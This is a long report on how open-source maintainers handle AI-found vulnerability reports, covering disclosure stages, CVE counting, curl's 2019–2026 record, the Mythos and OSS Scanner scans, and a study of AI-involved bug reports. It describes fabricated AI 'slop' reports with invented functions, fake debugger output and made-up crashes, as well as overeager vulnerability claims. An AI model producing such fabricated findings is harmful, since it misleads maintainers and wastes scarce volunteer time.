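# AI-found vulnerability reports in open source: maintainer acceptance, fixes and the cost of false positives

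## From a model's finding to an installed fix

Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software. Nearly all modern programs contain some open-source code, and much of that code depends on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what goes into a project and handle its security reports. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker read data, alter it or disable a service without permission. Large language models can now read source code and flag large numbers of suspected vulnerabilities. Most of the early reports written this way were what maintainers call slop, plausible-looking text that nobody had verified. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) says the reports improved markedly in the first months of 2026.

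A model's report of a possible vulnerability protects nobody until somebody checks it, convinces a maintainer, writes and releases a fix, and gets it installed on the machines running the old code. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after Kubernetes and other server software, divides this work into four stages: scanning, triage, developing and releasing fixes, and adoption. In April 2026 it described a bottleneck moving to later stages. Many projects could not get past triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, new, security-relevant and urgent. Kubernetes, which has more elaborate procedures, was starting to get stuck at developing and releasing fixes.

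### The path of one report

The process starts with a candidate finding, a suspected flaw that a model has flagged and no person has checked. The finder, who may be a lone researcher, a security firm or an AI company, is responsible for checking it. A careful finder builds a reproducer (an input or program that lets someone else trigger the flaw), runs it against the real software, and drafts and tests a fix. The CNCF contributors instead describe receiving demonstrations that do not compile, unit tests that never exercise the application, and exploits that attack a lookalike program the model wrote. Attacking a lookalike is easier for a model than attacking the real target, and CNCF takes such an exploit as a hint that the real target is not vulnerable.

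Most candidate findings never become reports to maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its parent Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project. Candidates can also stall because nobody has reviewed them. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates that Anthropic had collected by May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

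If the finding survives, the finder reports it privately. This is coordinated disclosure: the project gets time to prepare a fix, and publication follows once the fix is ready or a deadline passes, commonly after 45 to 90 days. The waiting has a price. As OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* puts the trade-off, every private day is one on which an attacker may find the same flaw while users know nothing, yet publication hands the flaw to every attacker at once. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation.)

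The report goes to maintainers by email or, on GitHub, through a form they have been able to turn on since 2022. GitHub's *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022) explains that a new report appears under "Needs triage" and becomes a draft security advisory when a maintainer accepts it. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) says that researchers were using this channel at record scale by late November 2026. If a project has neither turned on the form nor published a contact address, its maintainers may never see the report.

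The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is an exception to private disclosure. *Security bugs*, the kernel documentation's rules for reporters, requires anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public but keep the reproducer private. The kernel's security team has seen several researchers find the same bug this way at about the same time, often on the same day, so secrecy offers little protection.

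OpenSSF recommends acknowledging a report within one or two days, which confirms only that someone has seen it. The maintainers, or a small team of them in a larger project, then triage the report. They try the reproducer, work out which versions the flaw affects and put questions to the reporter. Many reports get no further than this, for mundane reasons. The kernel team will not process a report that names no version, and it may abandon one whose author cannot discuss it. If a project cannot reproduce the problem and the reporter has stopped replying, OpenSSF suggests sending a polite final note and not publishing an advisory.

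Each project judges the findings in its own code, even when a larger body did the scanning. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes AI findings that arrived with a drafted and separately reviewed patch. Each project's committee still decided what a finding meant for its code and fixed it on its own timeline.

A confirmed vulnerability then needs a patch, which CNCF makes the code owner's responsibility. Maintainers usually write the patch in private, because an observant attacker could learn the flaw from a public test. But this also means fewer people might notice if the patch breaks something or misses a case. If the patch isn't ready by the deadline, OpenSSF prefers releasing a partial patch that makes the attack much harder to releasing none. If there is no patch at all, it prefers disclosing the vulnerability anyway to staying silent.

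A finished patch may still be far from reaching users, because merging adds it to the project's main line of development, while most people run released versions. According to 商傳媒, maintainers in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws by November 15, 2026, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. Some of that gap is the normal wait for the next release, but some of it lasts longer. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses what Nisimi calls backport gaps, which are security fixes that are on a project's main branch but missing from a released version.

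Adoption is the last stage, and the project has little control over it. Linux distributions such as Debian repackage the new version, cloud providers roll it out, companies rebuild the products that contain it, and individuals choose whether to install it. Some projects warn distributors and providers in advance. Everyone else relies on public notices and databases, and *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that when database entries are missing or late, dependent projects don't learn promptly about updates they need. Prompt notice may not be enough either, since Aniszczyk and colleagues concede that organizations do not update fast enough even with AI tools producing patches as reports come in.

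### Three meanings of "valid"

Suppose a model reports a reproducible crash in the Linux kernel that occurs when someone mounts a deliberately corrupted disk image. An outside reviewer calls it a vulnerability because a malicious file can trigger memory corruption, but the kernel's maintainers class it as a regular bug and fix it as one. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, treats mounting a disk as a privileged operation and makes administrators responsible for what they mount.

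The report is valid in that the code misbehaves and a competent reviewer calls the flaw a vulnerability, but the project does not accept it as one. Acceptance depends on the project's threat model, which defines the attackers and kinds of use the project undertakes to defend against. Common examples of this disagreement are flaws that only someone who already has administrator rights can exploit, and flaws that arise only in a configuration the documentation tells users to avoid.

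The reviewer is not necessarily wrong to disagree with the maintainer. A distribution that mounts every USB stick on insertion might reasonably take the disk-image crash more seriously, and according to the kernel's documentation, distributions can have their own threat models. But the maintainer decides whether the flaw gets security handling, so "confirmed vulnerability" should mean a flaw that the project's own maintainers accept as a security problem. The share of checked findings that outside reviewers judge real is a separate measure, the reviewer true-positive rate.

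Most bugs reported to the Linux kernel's security team are regular bugs rather than security bugs, according to the kernel's documentation. In *Documentation*, the May 2026 patch message that proposed written criteria for telling them apart, Tarreau (2026) blamed automated tools for a rise in these misdirected reports. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the data-transfer tool curl, similarly complains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

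Reports that maintainers do not confirm as vulnerabilities fall into several groups, and lumping them together as "rejected" throws away most of the information:

- A **false positive** describes a flaw that does not exist, or one without the claimed security effect. If a real defect remains once the security claim falls away, the report belongs with the ordinary bugs.
- An **ordinary bug** is a real defect that maintainers do not regard as a security problem. OpenSSF advises them to close the security report and ask for a normal bug report, so the security tracker can show a closed case while the defect gets repaired elsewhere.
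- A **duplicate** may be correct in every detail. Someone else got there first.
- **"Won't fix"** is a decision about work. Maintainers may regard the behavior as intended, or the affected code as too old to touch, without disputing a word of the technical description.
- An **undecided** report has no verdict yet. Silence is hard to read, because kernel maintainers sometimes have to ignore AI-assisted reports of poor quality, and from outside that looks the same as a queue.

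### CVE records and GitHub advisories

Because verdicts on reports sit in private trackers, people tend to count public records instead. The best-known are CVE records, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities shared identifiers. Several hundred organizations, including software makers, open-source foundations and research firms, are allowed to assign them.

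A CVE count doesn't measure how many fixes exist. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), CNAs assign identifiers to vulnerabilities, "not Fixes", and should do so whether or not a fix exists. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier, though each may need its own update.

A CVE record is also only weak evidence that the maintainer agreed, even if the record has not been withdrawn. An assigner who cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should lean toward issuing the identifier. If the flaw is already public, the assigner closest to the product gets the first chance to issue one, but if it declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the program decides. Anyone may dispute the result, but withdrawal is rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 85 records rejected after publication among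 roughly 40,000 labeled 2025.

Bugs also get fixed without CVE identifiers, since the kernel's security team neither assigns CVEs nor requires them. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) gives three totals for a single Microsoft project, any of which could be used as the headline number: 59 reports to the kernel's developers, 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes.

A GitHub advisory is a notice published on GitHub that describes a vulnerability and the versions it affects. It often starts as a draft created when a private report is accepted. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* covers a study of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed about 8 percent. Developers rely on scanners and automatic alerts that use the reviewed advisories, so an unreviewed advisory can be published without triggering the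 alert that would prompt an update.

A tally of merged patches can count a change as a success even if the maintainers didn't think it made the software safer. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a possible example from OpenSC, a widely used smart-card library. A proposed change replaced a text-handling function, on the stated grounds that the function attracts scanner warnings and CVE claims. Eli Schwartz, who raised the case on a security mailing list, read it as an attempt to reduce automated reports, not necessarily a change that the maintainers thought made the library safer.

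### One batch, many acceptance rates

A reported success rate can depend more on the choice of denominator than on the quality of the findings. In an invented example, a finder has 100 candidate findings and time to check 50. Reviewers judge 40 of those real, and the finder reports all 40. Some months later, maintainers have confirmed 16 as vulnerabilities, classed 10 as ordinary bugs, marked 4 as duplicates of genuine flaws and dismissed 2 as false positives. The other 8 are undecided. Twelve of the 16 confirmed vulnerabilities have a merged fix, and 8 of those fixes are in a release.

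| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a real defect, duplicates included, among decided reports | 30 / 32 | 94% |
| Findings that reviewers judged real, among those checked | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities among decided reports | 16 / 32 | 50% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities among all reports sent | 16 / 40 | 40% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities with a released fix, among all reports sent | 8 / 40 | 20% |
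| Confirmed vulnerabilities among all candidates | 16 / 100 | 16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities with a released fix, among all candidates | 8 / 100 | 8% |

Almost any of these figures could be called the acceptance rate without an arithmetic error. The 80 percent figure applies to the 50 unchecked candidates only if the finder chose which ones to check at random. If the finder started with the most promising candidates, the rest will probably do worse. Leaving out undecided reports assumes that they will turn out like the decided ones, while including them counts each as a failure until someone rules on it. Including them therefore makes every recent batch look bad, which is one reason to give a date with the rate.

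A project's confirmation rate uses yet another denominator, all the security reports the project received in a period, from every sender. A careful finder's batch can have little visible effect on this rate when other people send many low-quality reports.

In August 2026, the *Issues found* page of the security firm Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases: 1,357 under "reported + confirmed", 213 with a fix open and 466 with a fix merged. These three groups add up to the total, which includes reports closed during triage. The first group probably contains those closed reports, so it can't be used to calculate a confirmation rate. The share of all reports with a merged fix, 23 percent, is more reliable.

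### Why discovery is not the test

Models have improved most at discovery, but their help to defenders should be judged by what happens afterward, mainly because the vulnerable program keeps running until someone replaces or shields it. A defender's finding has to pass through every stage above. An attacker with the same model and the same finding needs a working exploit but no maintainer's approval.

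Finding flaws was the main bottleneck when each one took an expert weeks. According to 商傳媒, a maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, told the companies that this is no longer so and that fixing vulnerabilities depends on maintainers' limited time. Aniszczyk and colleagues write that "fixes are more important than findings."

Finding a flaw has some value even without a fix, since users who know about it can sometimes switch off the affected feature. Slow adoption of a fix is also poor evidence against the finding, because users put off updates for reasons unrelated to who found the bug. But a report that stalls halfway can put users at risk as well as waste effort. OpenSSF warns that attackers can usually work out a flaw by reading the change that repairs it, so a fix that is public but not yet released can show them where to look before users have anything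 to install.

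## The curl project's record, 2019 to 2026

Daniel Stenberg founded the data-transfer tool curl almost thirty years ago. Curl has about 176,000 lines of C code and, by his estimate, more than 20 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions, game consoles and servers. A security team of seven maintainers judges vulnerability reports. For most of the time since early 2025, the team has published each report after closing it, including the worthless ones. Stenberg discusses the figures on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, and in a weekly email. The rates below are his own, and he usually rounds them.

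### Paying for reports

In April 2019 curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs. A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money. A low-severity flaw earned $500 and a critical one up to $10,000, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave in Brussels.

The bug bounty worked well for about five years. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) puts the confirmation rate for the earlier years somewhere above 15 percent. By the time it closed, the program had paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or at least $1,100 each. Separate figures give a similar rate. Curl had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years, according to daniel.haxx.se, and had counted 81 vulnerabilities by July 2025, or roughly one for every seven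 reports.

In 2025 the share of submissions that proved genuine fell below 5 percent. Most of the fall had happened by early July, when Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the share for the year so far was about 5 percent and that about 20 percent of submissions were AI slop.

Slop alone can't account for a drop of that size. Even excluding slop reports, the confirmation rate would have been only about 6 percent, so the other reports must have got worse too. Stenberg called some of these "human slop," meaning reports in which he often suspected AI but couldn't immediately see it. He also wondered whether five years of bounties had already uncovered the easy-to-find vulnerabilities.

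The report volumes lend some support to that second idea. curl received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025, and about the same in spring 2024, judging from Stenberg's email of May 18, 2026, which equates 18 reports with two months' worth two years earlier. Because the volume was flat and the share of real vulnerabilities was much lower, curl was receiving fewer real vulnerabilities, so the share did not fall only because bad reports were added to a steady number of good ones. I would not rely heavily on this, though, since 5 percent of half a year's reports is only two or three vulnerabilities.

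In one December week, curl received twelve submissions on HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's email of December 20, 2025.

In May 2025, someone submitted a fabricated report of a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test setup and output from GDB, a debugger that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. According to Brockmeier, the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake. Such reports take time to dismiss because debugger output is normally good evidence, which gives a maintainer reason to keep looking. Stenberg admitted wasting far too much time on this one. In an October 2026 talk, he dissected a similar report in which the crash and the contents of the processor's registers were also made up.

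By July 2025 Stenberg's public list of AI slop had 21 entries, six of them claims of buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory). He tried several remedies before changing the bug bounty payments. Reporters had to say on a form whether they had used AI, but they answered honestly for only three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public ridicule helped only somewhat.

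### AI findings that curl welcomed

While curl was receiving a growing number of low-quality AI-generated reports, other people were using AI to find real flaws in it. On August 11, 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a vulnerability that became CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg called it the first report curl had received in which AI seemed to have accurately identified a security problem.

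In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a researcher new to the project, reported a flaw in its code for FTP transfers protected by Kerberos, an authentication system. The flaw was real, but other bugs in the code made it unreachable. curl issued no CVE and removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 other possible flaws, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyzer.

The maintainers merged about 50 fixes from that first list. Rogers then sent lists of 47 and 158 issues. Stanislav Fort of the security firm AISLE sent about twenty candidates and separately reported an issue that curl confirmed as a vulnerability. The lists kept growing, and when Stenberg emailed on October 17, 2025, the maintainers had worked through 809 issues and fixed about 15 percent of them, or roughly 120.

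That 15 percent happens to match the bounty's old confirmation rate, but it counts all repaired defects, most of them ordinary bugs. Many of the other 85 percent were minor points that the maintainers didn't think worth changing or didn't quite agree with. Stenberg found remarkably few complete false positives in the early lists.

The accepted findings were mostly small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables, misread return codes and memory leaks in unusual situations. One leak had been in the Kerberos code for more than a decade. Stenberg thought the tools found so much partly because they can analyze source code without building it. Conventional analyzers need a working build, and curl can be built in too many ways to run them on every combination. The AI tools could also compare code with its comments and with the protocols it implements. In one case, ZeroPath or a similar tool found that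 curl's telnet code failed to escape a special byte as the protocol requires.

Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that by May 2026, scans with AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bugfixes over eight to ten months. He said "probably a dozen or more" of these were for published vulnerabilities, so perhaps one fix in twenty concerned security. For comparison, curl's April 2026 release alone included 282 bugfixes.

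For months, curl received good and bad AI reports at the same time. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December 2025, and that same week two of six HackerOne submissions were plainly slop. The following week, the project received the twelve failed submissions, but also a stream of good reports, some by email, and a fourth vulnerability for the January release. Counting only HackerOne submissions would therefore understate AI's contribution to curl at the time.

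### Leaving HackerOne and returning

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and sent reporters to GitHub's private reporting form. Stenberg gave three reasons: AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who argued hard for their findings but rarely helped to fix anything. He hoped that removing the money would remove the incentive to make things up.

On February 4 Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. By February 12 the number of reports had fallen, though slop had already turned up in the new inbox. He couldn't tell whether the drop would last or was a side effect of the new platform.

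The GitHub experiment lasted a month. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg complained, among other things, that GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports with no way to turn this off, and that curl could not publish invalid reports and mark them as invalid. On March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

On March 20 Stenberg reported that obvious slop was still rarer than before the bounty ended. By April 18 a new report was arriving every 20 hours on average, and he wrote that the time of large amounts of slop was over. Four days later, in *High-Quality Chaos*, he put the confirmation rate at around 15 to 16 percent, back to the 2024 level or slightly above it.

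The weekly volumes in this table are approximate conversions of figures that Stenberg gave in different forms:

| Period | Reports per week | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 | about 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 | about 5% |
| 2025 as a whole | about 4 | below 5% |
| April 2026 | about 8 | 15–16% |

The rate recovered, and many more of the reports that did not qualify as vulnerabilities now described real defects. In November 2026 Stenberg said that, on average, about 43 percent of that year's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs. Those bugs and the confirmed vulnerabilities, all of which needed repair, together accounted for more than half of the reports.

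The number of reports kept rising. On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours. In *The pressure* (2026), written later that month, Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a project record, and the September release came with 10 CVEs. Stenberg then announced 22 more for October.

All but one of the vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in the few years before May 2026 were of low or medium severity. The exception was published in October 2023. In his October talk, Stenberg said that curl was receiving many high-quality reports, with a low rate of slop, and that new findings tended to be less serious. Duplicate reports had also become common because several people were running the same tools on the same code.

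### The Mythos scan of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. Anthropic offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg signed up. He never received access and instead accepted an offer to have someone else run the model on curl and send him the results.

The report, dated May 6, covered 178,000 lines of code. According to the report, AI subagents read files in parallel, and the main session checked each candidate against the source before recording it. The result was five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" and about twenty ordinary bugs.

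curl's security team spent some hours on the five and accepted one, at low severity. Three were false positives, because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The team had fewer objections to the twenty bugs, among which Stenberg found barely any false positives. So the model was mostly right about how the code behaved, and went wrong over which behavior amounted to a security problem.

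Stenberg concluded that the excitement around Mythos was "primarily marketing," though he also wrote that AI analyzers in general were significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional tool. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* describes the argument that followed. Some security professionals thought the result reflected well on curl, which other tools had already searched thoroughly, and pointed out that Mythos had helped Mozilla find more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Others thought a model with Mythos's reputation should have found more.

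The scan probably missed a good deal. Less than three weeks later, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the June release, and it eventually published 18. Some of those may have been known before May 6, and others may have entered the code afterward. But curl tracks how long each vulnerability existed before someone reported it. The average age should fall if researchers are finding mainly new mistakes, and Stenberg saw no sign of that happening that spring. A single run by one person is also weak evidence of what the model could find with more effort or different instructions.

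The same thing happened in August. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort quotes Stenberg as writing on August 24 that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. Fort says AISLE's tools then found six vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells those tools and has an interest in publicizing the comparison, but Stenberg's email of September 5 confirms that most of the reports then in curl's queue came from AISLE. An empty list from one tool is rather weak evidence that the code has no vulnerabilities left, because it mainly reflects what that tool can find.

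Anthropic also did better on a later attempt. On September 15 Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a flaw that Stenberg called one of curl's worst in a long time. When curl uploads a file over HTTP/2, a malicious server can make it use memory it has already released and, under the right conditions, can run its own code on the user's machine. The curl project rated the flaw high severity, its first such rating since October 2023. It did not rate the flaw critical because the attack needs an upload of roughly the right size, knowledge of the victim's system and a particular pattern of memory use, and would usually just crash the program. Stenberg praised the report and its reproducer. One such finding may matter more to users than dozens of low-severity ones, but a confirmation rate counts them all equally.

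### Forty-five claims from OSS Scanner

curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, through which Anthropic scans participating projects on its own machines, at the end of October. On November 5 the project received an automated email disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding had its own report and reproducer, and many had a suggested patch.

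Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as of November 18:

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five include the finding that Anthropic had rated medium. The patch suggested for the completely wrong finding would have introduced the reported vulnerability into sound code.

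Forty-one of the 45 findings (91 percent) described a real problem, but curl confirmed 11 percent of the findings as vulnerabilities. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Many described problems that no user had run into.

As of November 18, the maintainers had not yet analyzed the 23 ordinary bugs, and eleven of the problems among the 45 still needed attention. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg was already wondering whether curl should stay in the program if the findings remained this trivial.

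He also pointed out that if curl had not asked for the scan, other people with capable models would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately. If so, the batch meant that curl did some of the work earlier, and it may have prevented some duplicate reports.

A smaller batch from June had a similar outcome. An engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. The curl maintainers confirmed one as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. Because the 22 issues varied in severity and may not all have been vulnerability claims, one in 22 is not directly comparable with the five in 45.

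### Why the reports improved

In the weeks before its reports improved, curl stopped paying for them and changed platforms twice. Better models arrived over the same period. When asked in April what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, nevertheless answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." Nobody can measure how much each of the three changes contributed, because they overlapped in a single project.

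They would not all have the same effects, however. Ending payments could plausibly reduce bad reports, but it is a poor explanation for the increase in good ones, since the money had also attracted skilled researchers. In April 2026, curl was receiving one report every 20 hours and confirming 15 to 16 percent of them, or about 1.3 vulnerabilities a week, compared with about 0.3 in 2024. The April release, with eight security fixes from a 49-day cycle, gives a similar rate of 1.1 a week. The obvious explanation is better tools and more people who know how to use them. AI tools were already supplying curl's pending vulnerabilities in December, before the project changed anything.

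The decline in slop is harder to attribute. It continued after curl returned to HackerOne, so the platform is unlikely to have been the main cause, though some slop senders may not have noticed the return. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the original problem. But according to HackerOne's figures, report volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, were flat or fell slightly over the year in which curl's rose sharply. A member of Stenberg's audience in Brussels also reported a 600 percent increase at a project that had never paid anyone. Money was evidently neither sufficient nor necessary for a surge in reports, although it could still have made curl's worse.

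When Stenberg asked on social media in April, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same improvement in reports. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Still, curl's decision about its own bounty can hardly explain the improvement at other projects.

Curl also changed its standard for confirming vulnerabilities. In autumn 2026 it began raising its requirements for low severity, so some findings that it would once have confirmed now count as ordinary bugs. This makes the gap between the 11 percent for the OSS Scanner batch and the 15 to 16 percent of April wider than it would be under a constant standard. Borderline cases required judgment even before the change. One reporter appealed to MITRE, which arbitrates disputes in the CVE program, after curl refused a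 CVE for a certificate-checking bug that required a hostname starting with a dot. MITRE sided with curl in June 2026. The series also has a gap in July, when curl accepted no vulnerability reports. From October 26, curl moved low- and medium-severity reports to its public issue tracker.

Other projects are likely to see different numbers. Few have had as much scrutiny as curl, which runs several code analyzers, tests itself continuously with random inputs, and has had several outside security audits. This probably leaves fewer serious flaws for a new tool to find. Curl's maintainers can also reject reports about behavior that its thorough documentation already warns users about, as they did with three of the five Mythos findings. But curl's fame may attract more careless reporters than a little-known library would. Stenberg expects any project that has not yet scanned its code with AI tools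 to find a huge number of flaws when it does. Many such projects have no full-time maintainer to assess the reports.

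## Studies of bug reports across many projects

Curl's record covers one heavily tested project and comes mostly from one maintainer's counts. *Copilot or Culprit* (November 2026) is a much broader study of 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. Liu, Lyu and colleagues worked out how people had used AI in each report and what the maintainers decided.

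The reports cover all kinds of bugs, from failed installations to security flaws. "Valid" here means that a maintainer agreed the bug was real. This standard is usually easier to meet than curl's, which requires the bug to be a vulnerability. However, a duplicate report can count as invalid even if the bug is real.

### How the study sorted reports

Liu and colleagues took the most-starred software repositories on GitHub in eight programming languages and kept those with 500 to 4,000 issues (entries in a project's public list of bugs and requests) over the period. They drew 100 at random from the 376 that qualified and added the Linux kernel. The sample therefore excludes small, quiet projects and most of the busiest ones.

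The language model GLM 5.3 labeled each report and the discussion under it according to written definitions. A DeepSeek model then labeled everything again, and three people settled the disagreements between the models. This process catches mistakes that only one model makes, but not cases where both misread a discussion in the same way.

The labels showed some AI involvement in 3,000 reports. Of these, 2,508 were AI-assisted, meaning that a person ran into a problem and used AI to diagnose it, reproduce it or write it up. Another 396 were AI-discovered, meaning that AI found the suspected bug. Maintainers suspected that AI had written the other 96 but never confirmed it.

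Two AI-found reports show how much quality varied. In January 2026, Browser-use received ten findings from an automated security scanner running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One warned that an attacker might control the address from which the program downloads a template. Somebody from the project replied that the address was hardcoded. In March, a person who admitted they were not an expert on the RISC-V processor family told the maintainers of the encryption library OpenSSL that Claude had found a backwards check in its RISC-V code. The code should have stopped if either of two inputs was missing, but it carried on if either was present. A maintainer recognized a copy-and-paste mistake and promised a fix and new tests.

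AI was involved in 0.7 percent of all bug reports in 2024, 1.9 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Reports of AI-discovered bugs grew fastest, from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026, so nearly all of the study's evidence about them is recent. The total number of bug reports in these public trackers stayed roughly level, without the kind of surge that hit curl's security inbox.

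### Private reports and hidden AI use

Such a surge would be hard to detect in public trackers, since most projects ask for vulnerability reports in private. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 GitHub-reviewed advisories published in 2026 up to September 23, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the previous three years. About 80 percent of the recent advisories it used for comparison came through notices that projects publish on their own GitHub repositories, up from 44 percent of those from July 2022 through August 2025. The flaws in such notices may never have appeared on a public tracker. Liu and colleagues' findings therefore apply best to bugs that people were willing to discuss publicly, and the worst bounty-seeking slop was probably submitted elsewhere.

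The study also counts AI use only where somebody mentioned or suspected it. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) found that senders had disclosed AI use in 14 percent of 1,786 proposed code changes that maintainers had marked as slop. People who send slop may be less candid than most, so that figure may not apply to bug reports. But curl also got few honest answers when it tried to make reporters declare their AI use on a form.

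If many of the reports with no known AI use did involve AI, the real difference between reports made with and without it could be larger than the study's comparisons suggest. People who admit to using AI may also be more careful than people who hide it, which would make AI-involved reports look better in the study than they are overall. Some of the rise from 0.7 to 8.3 percent could come from reporters becoming more open about using AI, perhaps because more projects now ask about it, though this is unlikely to explain most of a twelvefold increase.

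### More complete reports, similar validity

Liu and colleagues checked each report for seven things a maintainer needs, including the affected component, the conditions that trigger the bug, steps to reproduce it and the expected behavior. They rated 50.7 percent of AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with 33.8 percent of the others.

That raw gap exaggerates the difference, because reporters use AI more in some projects than in others, and much more in recent months. Python projects, for instance, supplied almost half of the AI-involved reports but less than a quarter of all reports. Liu and colleagues therefore compared AI-involved reports with other reports that the same project received in the same quarter. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to project-quarters with more AI-involved reports. On this comparison, the lead in completeness shrank from 17 points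 to 8.7 but remained statistically significant.

The same adjustment removed an apparent advantage in validity. Among reports on which maintainers had reached a verdict, 61.0 percent of the AI-involved ones were valid, compared with 51.3 percent of the others. Within the same project and quarter, the AI-involved rate was 0.37 percentage points lower, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. The raw gap evidently came from which projects and quarters people used AI in.

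The null result is unlikely to hide a large difference, because the range of uncertainty is fairly narrow. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of reports that were valid runs from 3.8 percentage points worse for AI-involved reports to 1.2 points better. So AI made reports tidier on average, but it did not make their claims noticeably more or less likely to be confirmed.

The average mostly reflects AI-assisted reports, which make up five-sixths of the AI-involved group. AI-discovered reports did worse. The share of these that maintainers confirmed was 10.9 percentage points lower than for other reports in the same project and quarter, a significant difference.

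### When maintainers never decide

That shortfall arose mainly because many reports had no verdict. By late October 2026, maintainers had reached no clear decision on 62.37 percent of AI-discovered reports. After adjustment, the undecided share was about 13 points higher than for other reports, though this difference just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Maintainers were not rejecting AI-discovered reports unusually often, since the valid, invalid and undecided shares must add up to 100 percent, which makes the invalid share about 2 points lower than for other reports.

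Liu and colleagues counted the actions maintainers took on each report within 30 days, such as asking for information, testing the bug or proposing a fix. AI-discovered reports received an average of 0.93 actions, compared with 2.00 for reports with no known AI involvement. Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports got a reply. AI-assisted reports, by contrast, received an average of 0.46 more actions than comparable reports, and about half of the extra actions were spent on checking the bug.

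The researchers suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate a theoretical flaw when no user has complained and no one is available to answer questions. That is plausible, but silence can have other causes. Of 160 AI-discovered reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comments. On GitHub, merging a fix can close the matching issue automatically. Because the study took its verdicts from maintainers' replies, some of those 71 reports may have led to fixes that it didn't count.

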